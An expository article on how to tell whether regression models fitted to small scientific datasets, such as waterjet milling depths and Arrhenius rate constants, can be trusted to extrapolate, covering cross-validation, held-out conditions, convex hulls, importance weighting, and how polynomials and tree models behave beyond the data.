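# Testing whether small-sample scientific models extrapolate: cross-validation, held-out conditions and synthetic benchmarks

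## Small scientific datasets and what counts as extrapolation

Extrapolation is prediction for conditions outside those that a set of measurements covers. Scientists and engineers often extrapolate, for example when they have measured an alloy's strength at five temperatures and need it at a higher one, or have calibrated a process on one material and want to run it on another. They usually use a regression model, a rule fitted to the measurements that predicts a number from known inputs such as temperature, composition or machine settings. The model gives a prediction for any input, so someone has to judge which predictions to trust.

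The most common check is cross-validation, in which the scientist sets aside part of the data and predicts it from the rest. A stricter version sets aside every measurement taken at one temperature or on one material. Scientists can also use a known physical equation to compute an artificial dataset, called a synthetic benchmark, for which they know the right answer everywhere. How useful each check is depends on what the data look like and on what counts as extrapolation in that case.

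### A typical dataset

Abrasive waterjet milling is a good example of a field with small datasets. A jet of water and abrasive grains wears a pocket into a piece of metal, and engineers want to predict the pocket's depth from the water pressure, the traverse speed (how fast the jet moves) and the flow rate of abrasive. Typical studies use 27 to 50 measurements, according to *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (Grewe and Frochte, 2026). One measurement can take hours of machine time plus a scan of the surface, and each new material needs a new set of measurements. Grewe and Frochte's own dataset, on the nickel alloy Inconel 718, is large by this standard. It has 155 measurements at five pressures from 1,000 to 5,000 bar, six speeds and six flow rates. The full grid would have 180 combinations. They discarded 25 of the measurements as impossible or unreliable, which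 left 130.

Other fields work with similarly small datasets. *Predictive Inorganic Synthesis based on Machine Learning using Small Data sets* (2025) models copper nanoparticle size from fewer than 30 experiments. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) assembles nine benchmark datasets of 158 to 4,175 rows. One of them, on melting temperatures, has 243 rows for 101 columns.

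The rows in such a table are usually grouped by condition. A condition is one setting of the controlled variables (a temperature, a composition, a batch, a site) at which the experimenter takes one or more samples. In the waterjet data, each pressure has roughly thirty measurements. Repeated measurements at one condition, called replicates, show how much the measurement itself varies. That variation sets a noise floor, an error that would remain even if the model were the true law.

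Repeating a measurement does not add a new condition. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a laboratory can press hundreds of small dents into a few reference steels to measure hardness and still have only as many independent hardness values as steels. Similarly, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units when the goal is to predict for a new person (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, *Model validation in machine learning*, 2026).

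### Fitting and scoring a model

To fit a model is to adjust it until its predictions match a set of samples, the training data. A flexible enough model can reproduce those samples exactly, so the scientist scores it on other samples, the test data. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the typical size of a miss in the units of the target, for example millimetres of depth. For m test samples with measured values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

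RMSE = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / m ].

R² compares the same squared errors with the spread of the test values around their own mean ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the test set's mean, and it has no lower limit. It also depends strongly on the spread of the test values, which is in its denominator. An RMSE of 0.2 mm gives an R² of 0.96 if the test depths have a standard deviation of 1 mm, but −3 if the standard deviation is 0.1 mm.

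A dataset of fifty samples is usually too small to set some aside as a separate test set. Random k-fold cross-validation reuses the data instead. The scientist shuffles the samples, divides them into k equal parts (folds), often five or ten, trains the model on all folds but one, and predicts the one left out. The scientist repeats this for each fold, so that every sample has a prediction from a model that was fitted without it. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as samples. Both procedures assign samples to folds individually and ignore the condition each came from, so a test sample will often have replicates in the training data.

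A few types of model recur in this work. Linear regression predicts the output as a weighted sum of the inputs. A decision tree sorts samples into groups by a series of thresholds (pressure above 3,000 bar, speed below 500 mm/min) and predicts the average of the training samples in the same group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resampling of the data. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. A Gaussian process weights the measured values by how similar their inputs are to the new input, and gives an uncertainty with each prediction. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training sets the weights.

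Tabular foundation models are more recent. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a neural network called TabPFN once, on around 100 million synthetic tables. Given a new table, it takes in the training rows and predicts the missing values in a single pass, with no further training. The newest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts up to a million rows. Hybrid models combine a physical equation with a fitted correction. Grewe and Frochte fit a four-constant equation for milling depth, then train a Gaussian process on the equation's errors.

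### What "outside the data" can mean

The simplest case of extrapolation is predicting at a value above or below every measured one, such as a pressure of 6,000 bar when the tests stopped at 5,000. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, give an example from American lakes. A straight line describes the relation between phosphorus and algal pigment (both on logarithmic scales) well enough over a moderate range, but it fails for very nutrient-poor and very nutrient-rich lakes. The training data may also not determine what happens outside their range. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, fitted a neural network to a noisy curve between x = 20 and x = 40 a thousand times, each from different random starting weights. The fits to the training data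 were nearly identical, but over the wider interval from 0 to 50 their RMSE ranged from about 29 to 185.

A point can also lie inside every measured range and still be new. Suppose a chemist has always raised temperature and pressure together. Low temperature with high pressure then falls within both ranges, yet nothing like it is in the data. The ranges define a box, and the samples occupy only part of it. A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the samples, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. SAS (2019), the statistical software company, uses the convex hull to explain why a model with several inputs may be extrapolating at a point inside the box, which statisticians call hidden extrapolation.

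Extrapolating by accident is easy and not uncommon. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients and searched for the inputs that gave the highest predicted response. The search returned high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because LDL is part of the total. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, projected a model of an Australian shrub's habitat onto the rest of the world. Of 10,785 locations whose climate lay within the reference data's range for every variable, 6,617 had combinations of values unlike those in the reference data.

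An unseen combination of settings can lie inside the hull. The waterjet grid has 25 untested combinations. One with measured neighbours on all sides lies inside the hull, while a missing corner of the grid lies outside it, even though each of its three settings occurs elsewhere in the data. How hard a missing combination is to predict depends on whether the variables interact. If the effects of pressure and speed are additive, data on each setting separately are enough to predict their combined effect.

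A new alloy family, production batch, laboratory or hospital may not lie "beyond" the old ones along any axis, in which case how new it is depends on how the data table describes it. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on databases of computed material properties, each leaving out one group, such as every compound containing one element or every crystal of one symmetry. In most tests, the left-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A model can place an unseen element near chemically similar ones if the table lists each element's electronegativity and position in the periodic table, but not if it gives only a label for each element.

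The physics may also change. A curve fitted to the density of water between 20 and 90 °C will be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand at 110 °C and atmospheric pressure, because the water has boiled. In a milder case, four of Grewe and Frochte's points lay at a boundary where the jet stops cutting properly and glazes the surface. Such a boundary can lie beyond the measured range or between two neighbouring conditions within it. Under covariate shift, the inputs met in use are distributed differently from the training inputs, but the law linking input to output stays the same. In a new regime that law changes, at least as far as the fitted model is concerned.

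Materials scientists also use "extrapolation" to mean predicting property values outside the training range, which a search for a record-breaking material requires. *Known Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes this from extrapolation to materials unlike those in the training set. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) tests the two separately, using new structural groups with property values inside the training range and familiar groups with values outside it.

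*Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, uses a rival definition in which a task counts as interpolation if the model turns out to predict it accurately. This definition is of little help for planning a test, because nobody can tell which predictions are risky until the model has been applied. It also makes successful extrapolation impossible, since any accurate prediction counts as interpolation.

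### The convex hull in many dimensions

The convex hull looks like the most rigorous of these boundaries, and it works well with two or three variables. With many variables it is no longer informative, because nearly every new point falls outside it, including points from the same source as the training data.

When there are many variables, a new sample often falls outside the ranges covered by a small dataset, even if it comes from the same distribution. If we draw one more sample after the first 50, the probability that it has the largest or smallest value on any one variable is 2/51, about 4%. With ten independent variables, the chance that it lies within all ten ranges is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67%. With a hundred, it is under 2%. The chance that it lies inside the convex hull of the 50 samples is lower still, because the hull lies within the box formed by these ranges.

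Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, in high dimensions, new points almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem holds in the limit, but it gives a sense of scale, since the threshold for d = 100 is about 10¹³ samples. They also tested real images, using a million ImageNet training photographs and numerical features from a pretrained network. The hull of the training images contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

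Balestriero and colleagues found that whether new samples fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A hundred columns of real data often reflect only a few underlying causes, but this does not help if the data follow a curve. People routinely add computed columns to scientific tables, which can turn interpolation into extrapolation without adding any information. Suppose the measurements are at 300, 400 and 500 K, and the table also lists the square of the temperature. A new sample at 450 K is between measured conditions, but its point (450, 202,500) lies outside the hull because the straight line joining its two neighbours passes above it, at 205,000. The same is true of every temperature that is not already in the table.

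If a dataset has more columns than rows, the convex hull test is uninformative because it counts almost every new point as extrapolation. The hull of n points lies in a subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions, and a new point almost never falls in that subspace, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

A model can be accurate outside the convex hull of its training data. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the forces on atoms from the atoms' arrangement. They reduced the descriptions of these arrangements to their main directions of variation. With two directions, every test point lay inside the hull, but with 10 to 20, almost none did, even in simulations of a 13-atom gold cluster that never rearranged itself. The models could still be accurate, and their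 errors were larger where the training data were sparser.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that knowing whether a test point lies inside the convex hull of the training data tells us almost nothing about how well a model will generalise. This is convincing for image recognition, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is harmless. Their test images came from the same collections as their training images, so a point outside the hull was only a new sample from a familiar source. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly reports that image test samples all fall outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. A pressure of 6,000 bar, by contrast, is beyond the data however many columns the table has, and this is clear from the pressure alone. Whether a prediction is an extrapolation therefore has to be judged by the physical variables, the few quantities that the experimenter controls and the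 law depends on.

### Writing down the intended conditions

Evaluation should therefore begin before any model exists. Kutz and colleagues advise first deciding whether a task needs interpolation, extrapolation or both, and Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new when the model is used before choosing how to split the data. In practice, this means listing the conditions in which the model will be used and how far each is from the measured conditions. For a workshop that owned the Inconel data, the list might look like this.

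| Intended use | Relation to the data | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 bar, other settings as measured | Between measured pressures | Half a step from the nearest pressures |
| A combination missing from the grid | Unseen combination of seen values | Number of settings to change to reach a measured combination |
| 6,000 bar | Beyond the range | One step, or a quarter of the measured span |
| A titanium alloy | Unseen group | No number available, since the data cover one alloy |
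| Settings close to surface glazing | Possibly a new regime | Distance to the boundary, if anyone has located it |

The data in the titanium row come from a single alloy, so they contain no evidence of how much alloys differ, however they are split.

For combinations of several variables, linear regression provides a measure of distance called the leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training inputs and x is the new input. Leverage grows as x moves away from the centre of the data, and it accounts for which variables move together. Its average over the training samples is p/n, the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of samples. A common rule is to flag a new point if its leverage exceeds the largest in the training data. For the impossible diabetes patient, Ash and colleagues found a leverage of 8.62 against a training maximum of 0.18. The rule can miss points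 in an empty region in the middle of the data, so the list is still needed.

The size of an extrapolation also depends on the variable used to measure it. A step from 5,000 to 6,000 bar raises the pressure by 20%, but the waterjet's kinetic energy scales as pressure to the power 3/2 and rises by 31%. Distance alone doesn't determine the size of the error. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of stable extrapolation, relates how far one can go beyond the training domain to the regularity (roughly, the smoothness) of the function being learned. In waterjet cutting, efficiency saturates, and a simple power law in pressure overestimates the depth at high pressures. Extrapolating by one more pressure step would be a small matter if depth did follow such a law.

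## What random cross-validation measures, and what it cannot see

Random cross-validation estimates how large a model's errors would be on new samples from the same source as its training data. For the Inconel dataset, such a sample would be another pocket milled at one of the five measured pressures. None of the uses in the workshop's list involves samples like these, so a model can have an excellent cross-validation score and fail at all of them. With only a few dozen samples, the cross-validation estimate is also quite uncertain.

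### What k-fold cross-validation estimates

Suppose that the samples are independent draws from one distribution P, and that each draw gives some inputs x and a measured value y. Let R(m) be the average squared error, on new draws from P, of models trained on m samples. A scientist with n samples normally fits the final model to all of them, and the error of such a model is R(n) on average. Cross-validation never tests that model. It trains k other models, each on n(k − 1)/k samples, and averages their squared errors on the samples left out:

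CV = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))²,

where f̂₋ᵢ is the model fitted without the fold that contains sample i. Each left-out sample is a new draw from P for the model that predicts it, so the expected value of CV is R(n(k − 1)/k).

Cross-validation tends to overstate the final model's error a little, because it trains on fewer samples and models usually get worse with less training data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give a formula, due to Rosset and Tibshirani, for the expected squared error of linear regression with p normally distributed inputs. It simplifies to R(m) = σ²(1 + p/(m − p − 1)), where m is the number of training samples and σ² is the noise variance. With ten inputs and 30 samples, the final model's expected squared error is 1.53σ². Five-fold cross-validation trains on 24 samples at a time, so its expected estimate is 1.77σ², which is 16% too high. The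 leave-one-out estimate is only 2% too high.

Cross-validation is worth using for small datasets and flexible models, because a model that reproduces 30 samples exactly has a training error of zero whatever its real accuracy. Some statisticians doubt that it improves on the training error, and there is support for this when samples are large. The k-fold estimate of the error is too high and the training error is too low, but *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2024) proves that, as the number of samples n grows, the k-fold bias never shrinks faster than the bias of the training error. This result applies to models that change little when one sample is removed, and even then the training error can fail. For a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the measured values of the most similar samples, the training error gives valid error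 bars only if the number of neighbours grows faster than √n.

A cross-validation score also carries little information about the particular model the scientist has fitted. Bates and colleagues proved this for ordinary linear regression, assuming that the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance. The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the estimated coefficients. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted values, because adding a linear function of the inputs to the measurements shifts each prediction by the same amount as its measurement and leaves the errors unchanged. For a given set of inputs, the estimated coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so the score is independent of the model's true error.

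A cross-validation score is best read as a measure of how well a fitting procedure performs at a given sample size, because it estimates the average error over all the datasets that the experiment could have produced. If a second laboratory repeated every measurement at identical settings, its cross-validation score would be exactly as informative about the first laboratory's model as the first laboratory's own score. The difference between this average and the model's own error matters most when the number of coefficients is a sizeable fraction of the number of samples, as it often is in small scientific datasets. With few coefficients and many samples, the two are nearly equal.

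### How uncertain the score is

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated classifiers, models that assign samples to categories, and compared their cross-validated accuracy with their accuracy on 10,000 new samples, which was about 75%. For a choice between two categories, Varoquaux concluded that cross-validated accuracy can be off by about 15 percentage points either way with 30 samples, 10 with 100 samples, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. These are 90% ranges and assume independent samples. The 642 brain-imaging studies in Varoquaux's survey had a median sample size of 89.

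If a regression model's m prediction errors are independent and normal, its RMSE has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2m), which is 13% for 30 samples and 9% for 60. Two models whose RMSEs differ by 5% are therefore hard to tell apart with this much data, although comparing them on the same samples helps somewhat.

People often use the spread of the errors across samples or folds as an error bar for the score. This interval is too narrow because every sample is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 samples with 1,000 inputs, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be 1.6 times wider to meet the 10% target. Their corrected procedure estimates the variance over many subsamples. They call it nested cross-validation, a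 name that more often refers to a way of tuning models.

R² can also mislead when the folds are small. *Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) examined a published analysis of a psychology experiment in which the model had a single yes-or-no input, and so could hardly overfit. With ten-fold cross-validation on 113 ratings, the average R² was −0.88, mostly because one fold of 11 ratings had an R² of −8.077. Nearly all the ratings in that fold were at the top of the nine-point scale, so the fold's own mean, which R² uses as its benchmark, predicted them almost perfectly. Over the 15 datasets in the analysis, computing R² once from the pooled predictions raised the lowest value from −0.88 to −0.15. The RMSE was almost the same on new data as on the training data, as expected for such a simple model. For small folds, it is safer to pool the predictions and report the RMSE.

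In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) recommend repeating the random split many times and averaging the scores. They measure the benefit as a sample gain, meaning how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady score. In a simulated regression with 1,000 training samples, 200 random splits gave a gain of about 5 for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and about 15 for a less stable method. With 5 to 100 training samples, 20 splits gave gains between 2.2 and 10.5, with the smallest gains at 5 to 10 samples.

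These gains are relative to a single split that tests on a fifth of the data. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation already tests every sample, which accounts for a factor of about five. The rest comes from averaging over differently trained models, so unstable methods benefit most. There is also a limit to what repetition can do. If one split has variance v, and the scores from two splits of the same data have covariance τ, the average over S splits has variance

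v/S + τ(S − 1)/S.

As S grows, this falls towards τ but not below it, because all the splits reuse the same few samples. In the 2017 simulations, 50 repeated splits gave error bars only slightly narrower than those of leave-one-out cross-validation, so the two papers are consistent. Repeating the split takes little compute on small datasets and is worth doing, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 samples.

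Repeating cross-validation with new random splits does not change the expected score. Eve and colleagues present this as a merit, because the average over any number of splits is an unbiased estimate of the error at the given training size. That error is for new samples from the distribution that produced the dataset. If the samples of interest come from elsewhere, averaging over many splits gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity, as Baygin and colleagues point out for predictions on new patients. Even after a thousand reshuffles of the Inconel data, every test pocket would still come from one of the same five pressures.

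### Replicates on both sides of a split

Replicates cause a more specific problem. Suppose that every condition has several replicates, and that the noise in each has variance σ². The crudest possible model is a table that lists the mean of the training samples at each condition. It contains no relation between one condition and another. When random cross-validation leaves out a sample and m replicates of it remain in the training data, the table predicts the left-out sample with an expected squared error of

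σ²(1 + 1/m).

With nine replicates in training, a table of condition means has an RMSE of 1.05σ, 5% above the noise floor. The true law would score σ, so hardly any model could do visibly better than the table. The table has no entry for a new condition, and its error there is as large as the differences between conditions. Random cross-validation therefore favours models that memorise condition means, and does so more strongly as the number of replicates grows.

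Flexible models can build such a table without anyone intending it. A decision tree can do so with one threshold between each pair of neighbouring temperatures. Even when the condition is not an input, a model can identify it from humidity, batch number or date, if these differ between conditions, and return its mean.

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a classification problem. A six-metre test pipe carried air and water at 15 combinations of flow speeds. Each combination had three 30-second pressure recordings, one with no leak, one with a single open hole and one with two. The standard procedure cuts each recording into 52 overlapping windows and treats them as separate samples. When the later part of every recording served as test data, the classifier identified the right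 leak state 93.3% of the time. When all windows from one flow condition were left out of training, accuracy fell to 59.1%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 34.1%.

Suleiman and colleagues also removed the flow speeds from the inputs, which caused part of that drop. With the flow speeds included, accuracy at unseen conditions was 62.6%, so the change of split accounts for about 31 of the 34 points. A weakness of the audit is that six of the 15 conditions had lost their labels, which the researchers had to infer. On the nine labelled conditions, accuracy was lower, at 50.9%. With both splits, the standard deviation over ten training runs was below one percentage point, so this small spread did not show which score applied to a new flow condition.

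Compiling a dataset from the literature can also introduce duplicates. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) audited a large database of published solar cells and found massive duplication, so random splits tested whether models could recall recipes from their training data. Thirteen models performed similarly on the weaker splits, including random ones, but neural networks were significantly better than tree-based models on cells from institutions absent from the training data.

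Replicates may also share an error. Suppose an experimenter measures all ten replicates at each temperature on one day, and the day's calibration shifts them all by the same amount. If the shift has the same standard deviation σ as the noise, the table of means still has a random cross-validation RMSE of 1.05σ, because the shift cancels between training and test samples. If the experimenter returns to the same temperature on another day, the typical error is 1.76σ, which combines the old shift, the new shift and the fresh noise. Random cross-validation therefore underestimates the noise floor whenever replicates share a cause of error. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, argues more generally that cross-validation assumes independent samples from one distribution and cannot detect when they are not.

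Random splits are still valid for some purposes. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the flight of small drones, describes cross-validation as an estimator for a particular way of resampling, "not a universal property of a model". If a laboratory wants to fill in a lost replicate at a condition it has already measured, random cross-validation estimates the right error, as long as the replicates share no hidden error.

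### An example with a known answer

The effect on extrapolation is easiest to see where the true law is known. The following example is a calculation, with no real experiment behind it. Arrhenius' law describes how the rate constant k of a chemical reaction rises with the absolute temperature T:

k = A exp(−E/(RT)), or equivalently ln k = ln A − E/(RT).

Here A is a constant, R = 8.314 J/(mol·K) is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reacting molecules must overcome. Let E be 50 kJ/mol. A chemist measures the rate ten times at each of 300, 310, 320, 330, 340 and 350 K, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in ln k (about 10% in k). The reactor will run at 400 K.

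The chemist tries three models. The first is a straight line in 1/T, which has the form of the true law. The second is a straight line in T, a natural choice because a plot of ln k against temperature looks nearly straight. The third is the table of condition means. It has no entry for 400 K, so it returns the mean at the nearest measured temperature, 350 K, as a fully grown decision tree would.

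| Model | Expected random cross-validation RMSE, in ln k | Prediction of k at 400 K |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in 1/T | 0.102 | Good to about 5% |
| Straight line in T | 0.111 | 2.2 times too high |
| Table of condition means | 0.105 | 8.6 times too low |

The scores can be calculated for ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 54 samples. The line in 1/T has the right form, so its errors are the noise plus a small contribution from estimating two coefficients, and its RMSE is 0.1 × √(1 + 2/54) = 0.102. The line in T has these errors plus a misfit, because ln k bends slightly when plotted against T. Between 300 and 350 K the root-mean-square misfit is 0.044, less than half the noise. Errors from separate causes add as squares, so the total is √(0.102² + 0.044²) = 0.111. The table has an average of nine training replicates per temperature, so its RMSE is 0.1 × √(1 + 1/9) = 0.105.

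Each of these scores is uncertain by about 0.1/√120 = 0.009, which is as large as the biggest difference between them. All three models have an R² of about 0.99 because the rate varies so much between 300 and 350 K.

At 400 K the same models' predictions differ by a factor of almost 19. The line in T, whose misfit in ln k was 0.044 within the data, is off by 0.77 at 400 K, or a factor of 2.2. The table is worse, because the true rate rises 8.6-fold between 350 and 400 K and the table's prediction does not rise. Yet the table has a better expected cross-validation score than the line in T, so a chemist choosing between these two models by score would, on average, choose the worse one for the reactor. The line in 1/T is accurate to about 5% if the same law still holds at 400 K.

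The chemist can compare the two lines more carefully by taking the difference of their squared errors on each sample, which cancels most of the shared noise. Even then, the expected difference is the square of the misfit, 0.044² = 0.0019, and its standard error is about 2 × 0.1 × 0.044/√60 = 0.0011. The expected difference is therefore only about 1.7 standard errors, and more than half of such experiments would fall short of the usual threshold of two. Reaching an expected difference of three standard errors would take about 190 measurements at these six temperatures. Leaving out every measurement at 350 K would reveal the table's failure immediately.

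Eve and colleagues found a similar weakness in real data. They compared pairs of image classifiers trained on 24 to 640 images, using a standard significance test within a single cross-validation run. In 14 cases, they knew from a very large test set that one classifier was better on average. In nine of these, the test with 20 splits missed the difference in all 50 runs. Average scores from repeated splits often ranked the classifiers correctly, especially with more training data. But a chemist with one dataset cannot easily tell whether a small difference in scores reflects a real difference in performance.

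This difficulty arises generally when several models fit the same data. Keevers gives an example, adapted from Gelman and colleagues, in which a farmer grows crops in sunny and dark patches with different amounts of fertiliser. Because the design is unbalanced, two models describe the yields well. In one, yield rises linearly with fertiliser and sunlight adds a constant. In the other, yield follows an S-shaped curve in fertiliser and sunlight has no effect. The models can disagree about combinations of light and fertiliser that the farmer never tried, and more random splits of the existing yields will not show which is right.

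### Reweighting the score for new conditions

Since the trouble is that the training inputs and the intended inputs have different distributions, one might try to correct the score for the difference. Under covariate shift this is possible, within limits. Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs and q(x) the density of the inputs met in use, whose distribution is Q. Let L(x) be a model's expected squared error at input x, which is the same in both settings because the law linking input to output is the same. The error in use is

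R_Q = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx.

The second integral averages the loss times a weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), over the training distribution. The weight makes samples that resemble the intended inputs count for more.

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller applied this identity to cross-validation by multiplying each left-out sample's loss by its weight before averaging. They proved that the expected value of the leave-one-out version equals the error in use of models trained on n − 1 samples. The proof holds for any model and any loss function if the weights are known and finite.

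They also tested it on a toy problem. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy samples of a curve, with training inputs spread around 1 (standard deviation 0.5) and test inputs around 2 (standard deviation 0.25). A tuning parameter set how strongly the fit favoured training samples near the test inputs. The mean squared test error was 0.356 when they tuned by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version, close to the 0.069 that the best parameter value for each dataset would have achieved.

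This is a large improvement, but it depends on having some samples near the test inputs. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how many samples a weighted average really uses. For the toy problem it is about 10 of the 150 samples. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models when the data change, examines what happens when the training data barely overlap the region of intended use. The few training samples in that region then receive very large weights, and the score depends almost entirely on them. With a dataset of 60, it could easily depend on a single measurement.

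The identity breaks down where there is no overlap. The step that introduces the weight multiplies and divides by p(x), which is possible only where p(x) is above zero. If some intended inputs lie where p(x) = 0, the error in use has two parts:

R_Q = ∫ L(x) w(x) p(x) dx + ∫ L(x) q(x) dx,

where the first integral runs over inputs with p(x) > 0 and the second over those with p(x) = 0. Weighted cross-validation estimates the first part. No training sample falls in the second region, so no weighting of the training samples can estimate its contribution. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call their setting "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training samples are few but not absent.

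In the Arrhenius example, the training distribution puts a probability of 1/6 on each measured temperature, and the intended distribution puts all of it on 400 K. Every sample therefore has a weight of zero divided by 1/6, which is zero. The weighted cross-validation score is then exactly zero for the line in 1/T, the line in T and the table of means, although their real errors at 400 K are very different. If the reactor were to run at 340 and 350 K instead, the method would work. The weights would be 3 for the 20 samples at those temperatures and zero for the other 40, giving a less precise score for the right conditions.

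Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extended the method to cases where the intended inputs go beyond the training inputs. They apply the weights only to the part of the intended inputs inside the training region. For the part outside it, they use validation samples from there with measured outcomes. For the rate constant, this would mean measuring it at 400 K.

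## What regression models predict beyond their data

The chemist's three models fit the rate constants measured between 300 and 350 K about equally well, yet they differ almost 19-fold at 400 K. Some disagreement of this kind would remain however many measurements the chemist took at the same six temperatures. Take any function that fits the measurements and add to it

c (T − 300)(T − 310)(T − 320)(T − 330)(T − 340)(T − 350).

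The added term is zero at all six temperatures, so the new function fits the data exactly as well as the original for every value of c. At 400 K the product is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, so c can be chosen to give any prediction there. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make the general point in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that a region without data provides no information about the function there, so any statistical guarantee needs an additional assumption.

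Researchers can calculate how much an assumption about a function helps with extrapolation. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, define the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions as the largest disagreement, within a distance δ of the data, between two members of the class that agree on the data. It is zero for straight lines. It is infinite for functions that only increase or only decrease, because the curve can change by any amount just past the last point. It is 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in size, because one function can rise as fast as allowed while the other falls equally fast.

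These figures hold even if the chemist knows the curve between 300 and 350 K exactly. The steepest slope of ln k in that range is 0.067 per kelvin. If the chemist assumes that the slope never exceeds 0.07 in magnitude, two curves that agree up to 350 K can still differ at 400 K by as much as 2 × 0.07 × 50 = 7 in ln k, a factor of about 1,100. If the chemist also knows that the rate rises with temperature, the maximum difference halves to 3.5, still a factor of 33.

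Any model that returns a single number at 400 K therefore relies on a stronger assumption than these. For most models, the assumption follows from the formula, and the person fitting the model may not have chosen it deliberately.

### Polynomials

When x is large, the highest-power term dominates a polynomial of degree p, f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₚxᵖ. An error of ε in aₚ changes the prediction by εxᵖ, which may be too small to notice within the range of the data but very large outside it. The table shows what happens if the chemist fits ln k with polynomials in T.

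| Degree | Expected random cross-validation RMSE, in ln k | Typical error in ln k at 400 K | The same error as a factor in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 86 | about 10³⁷ |

The straight line is wrong at 400 K because the true curve bends. The cubic and the degree-five polynomial can bend, and their errors come almost entirely from measurement noise. The standard error of a prediction is σ√h, where h is the leverage of the new point. At 400 K the leverage is 0.34 for the straight line and about 740,000 for degree five.

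The degree-five polynomial has six coefficients, so it passes exactly through the six condition means. It therefore makes the same predictions as the table of means at every measured temperature, and the two models get identical scores in random cross-validation. At 400 K, however, the table's error is 8.6-fold and the polynomial's is far larger.

### Trees and forests

Since the trees in a random forest predict averages of training targets, the forest's prediction is itself a weighted average of those targets,

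f̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ(x) = 1,

and can never exceed the largest yᵢ or fall below the smallest. The weights also stop changing at the edge of the data. Every threshold in a tree lies between two training values, so an input above the highest training value ends up in the same group as that value. As Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, note, a forest predicts a constant outside its data. A forest trained on the Inconel pockets gives the same depth at 6,000 bar as at 5,000 bar with the other settings unchanged. Boosted trees add corrections together, so their sum can stray somewhat outside the range of the targets, but it is constant beyond the last threshold too.

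The spread among a random forest's trees, often used as a measure of uncertainty, is misleading outside the data because all the trees fail in the same way. At 400 K, each fully grown tree trained on the chemist's data predicts an average of resampled measurements at 350 K. These averages differ between trees by about 0.03 in ln k, while the forest's error is 2.1.

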